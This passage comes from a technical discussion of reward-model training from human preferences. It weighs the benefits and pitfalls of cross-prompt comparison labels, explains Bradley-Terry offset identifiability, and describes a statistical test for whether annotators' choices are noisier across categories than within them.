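Cross-prompt labels can make rankings within a prompt worse if the model lacks a feature that matters. In the earlier example with trivia answers and essays, people slightly disliked length, but Essay 2 was 0.5 units better than Trivia 1 because they valued essays for other reasons. The two are equally accurate and the essay is 300 words longer, so a model with no feature for essays would fit this gap with a weight of about +0.17 per 100 words. It would then score longer responses higher on every prompt, even though people slightly dislike length. Comparisons within a prompt avoid this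 error because the value of the prompt cancels. A developer who adds cross-prompt labels should also give the model features of the prompt, such as its topic, and check that accuracy within prompts has not fallen.

### Whether people can judge such pairs

Negahban and colleagues object that it makes little sense to compare a car with a phone. This objection is strongest when the question is vague, like "Which is better?", and has no clear answer. A more specific question, like "Which would you rather win in a raffle?", does have a clear answer, but it measures the items' value as prizes, which may depend on resale prices. The resulting offset between the two groups' scores is therefore useful only for similar decisions. A developer who needs a safety filter could likewise ask which of two responses would do more harm if the assistant sent it.

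Data on products people buy together would not make scores comparable across groups. Negahban and colleagues also analyse choices between bundles with one item from each of two categories, such as jeans and shirts. If a bundle's utility is the sum of its items' utilities, adding a constant to every shirt's utility adds the same constant to every bundle and changes no choice.

Measuring how strongly people prefer one item to another does not supply offsets either. *ResponseRank* trains reward models on comparisons ranked from the strongest preference to the weakest, using signals such as response time or agreement between annotators. Each ranking ends with an artificial entry whose score is fixed at zero. This zero represents a comparison with no difference in utility, whereas the zero in Safe RLHF represents an item on the boundary of safety. The zero in *ResponseRank* fixes the size of the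 gaps between items but not the offsets, because adding a constant to every poem's utility leaves the gaps between poems unchanged. The paper states that its method has the same limitation as the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data might show that the gap between two poems is larger than the gap between two programs, but not whether a poem is better than a program.

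Even when a cross-prompt question makes sense, people may answer it less reliably because they have to understand two requests and judge how well each response meets its own. The theorem on label accuracy and the simulations both assume that this does not happen. In the numerical example above, the advantage of cross-prompt labels disappears if annotators are about 30% less sensitive to a given gap when the prompts differ.

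Some human evidence suggests caution about judgements on an absolute scale. *ResponseRank* uses MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses to 5,323 prompts and marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these stated strengths raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by only 0.6 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which could easily be chance. Using the agreement between four annotators instead raised it by 3.0 points. According to the paper, the likely reasons for the small gain from stated strengths are that people report them inconsistently and that the two labels were unevenly distributed. The workers always compared responses to the same prompt, so this does not measure how well people compare across prompts.

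An analyst can measure whether a customer's choices are noisier across categories than within them by using two links between the same groups. Phone Z is 1 unit better than Car A and 2 units better than Car B, so the customer should choose it over them 73.1% and 88.1% of the time. Those rates give log-odds of 1 and 2, and the difference of 1 matches the gap between the cars when she compares them directly. If her choices across categories were twice as noisy, the log-odds would be 0.5 and 1, and would differ by only 0.5. The offset between the groups cancels from the difference, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12.

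The test detects extra noise but not a change of standard. Suppose the customer judges each item against what is normal for its category. Phone Z is then a poor phone and Car A an excellent car, so she picks the phone over Car A only 11.9% of the time, and over Car B 26.9% of the time. The log-odds are −2 and −1, which again differ by 1, so her answers pass the test. The fitted model would then give the average phone and the average car the same score, although she values the average phone 3 units more.
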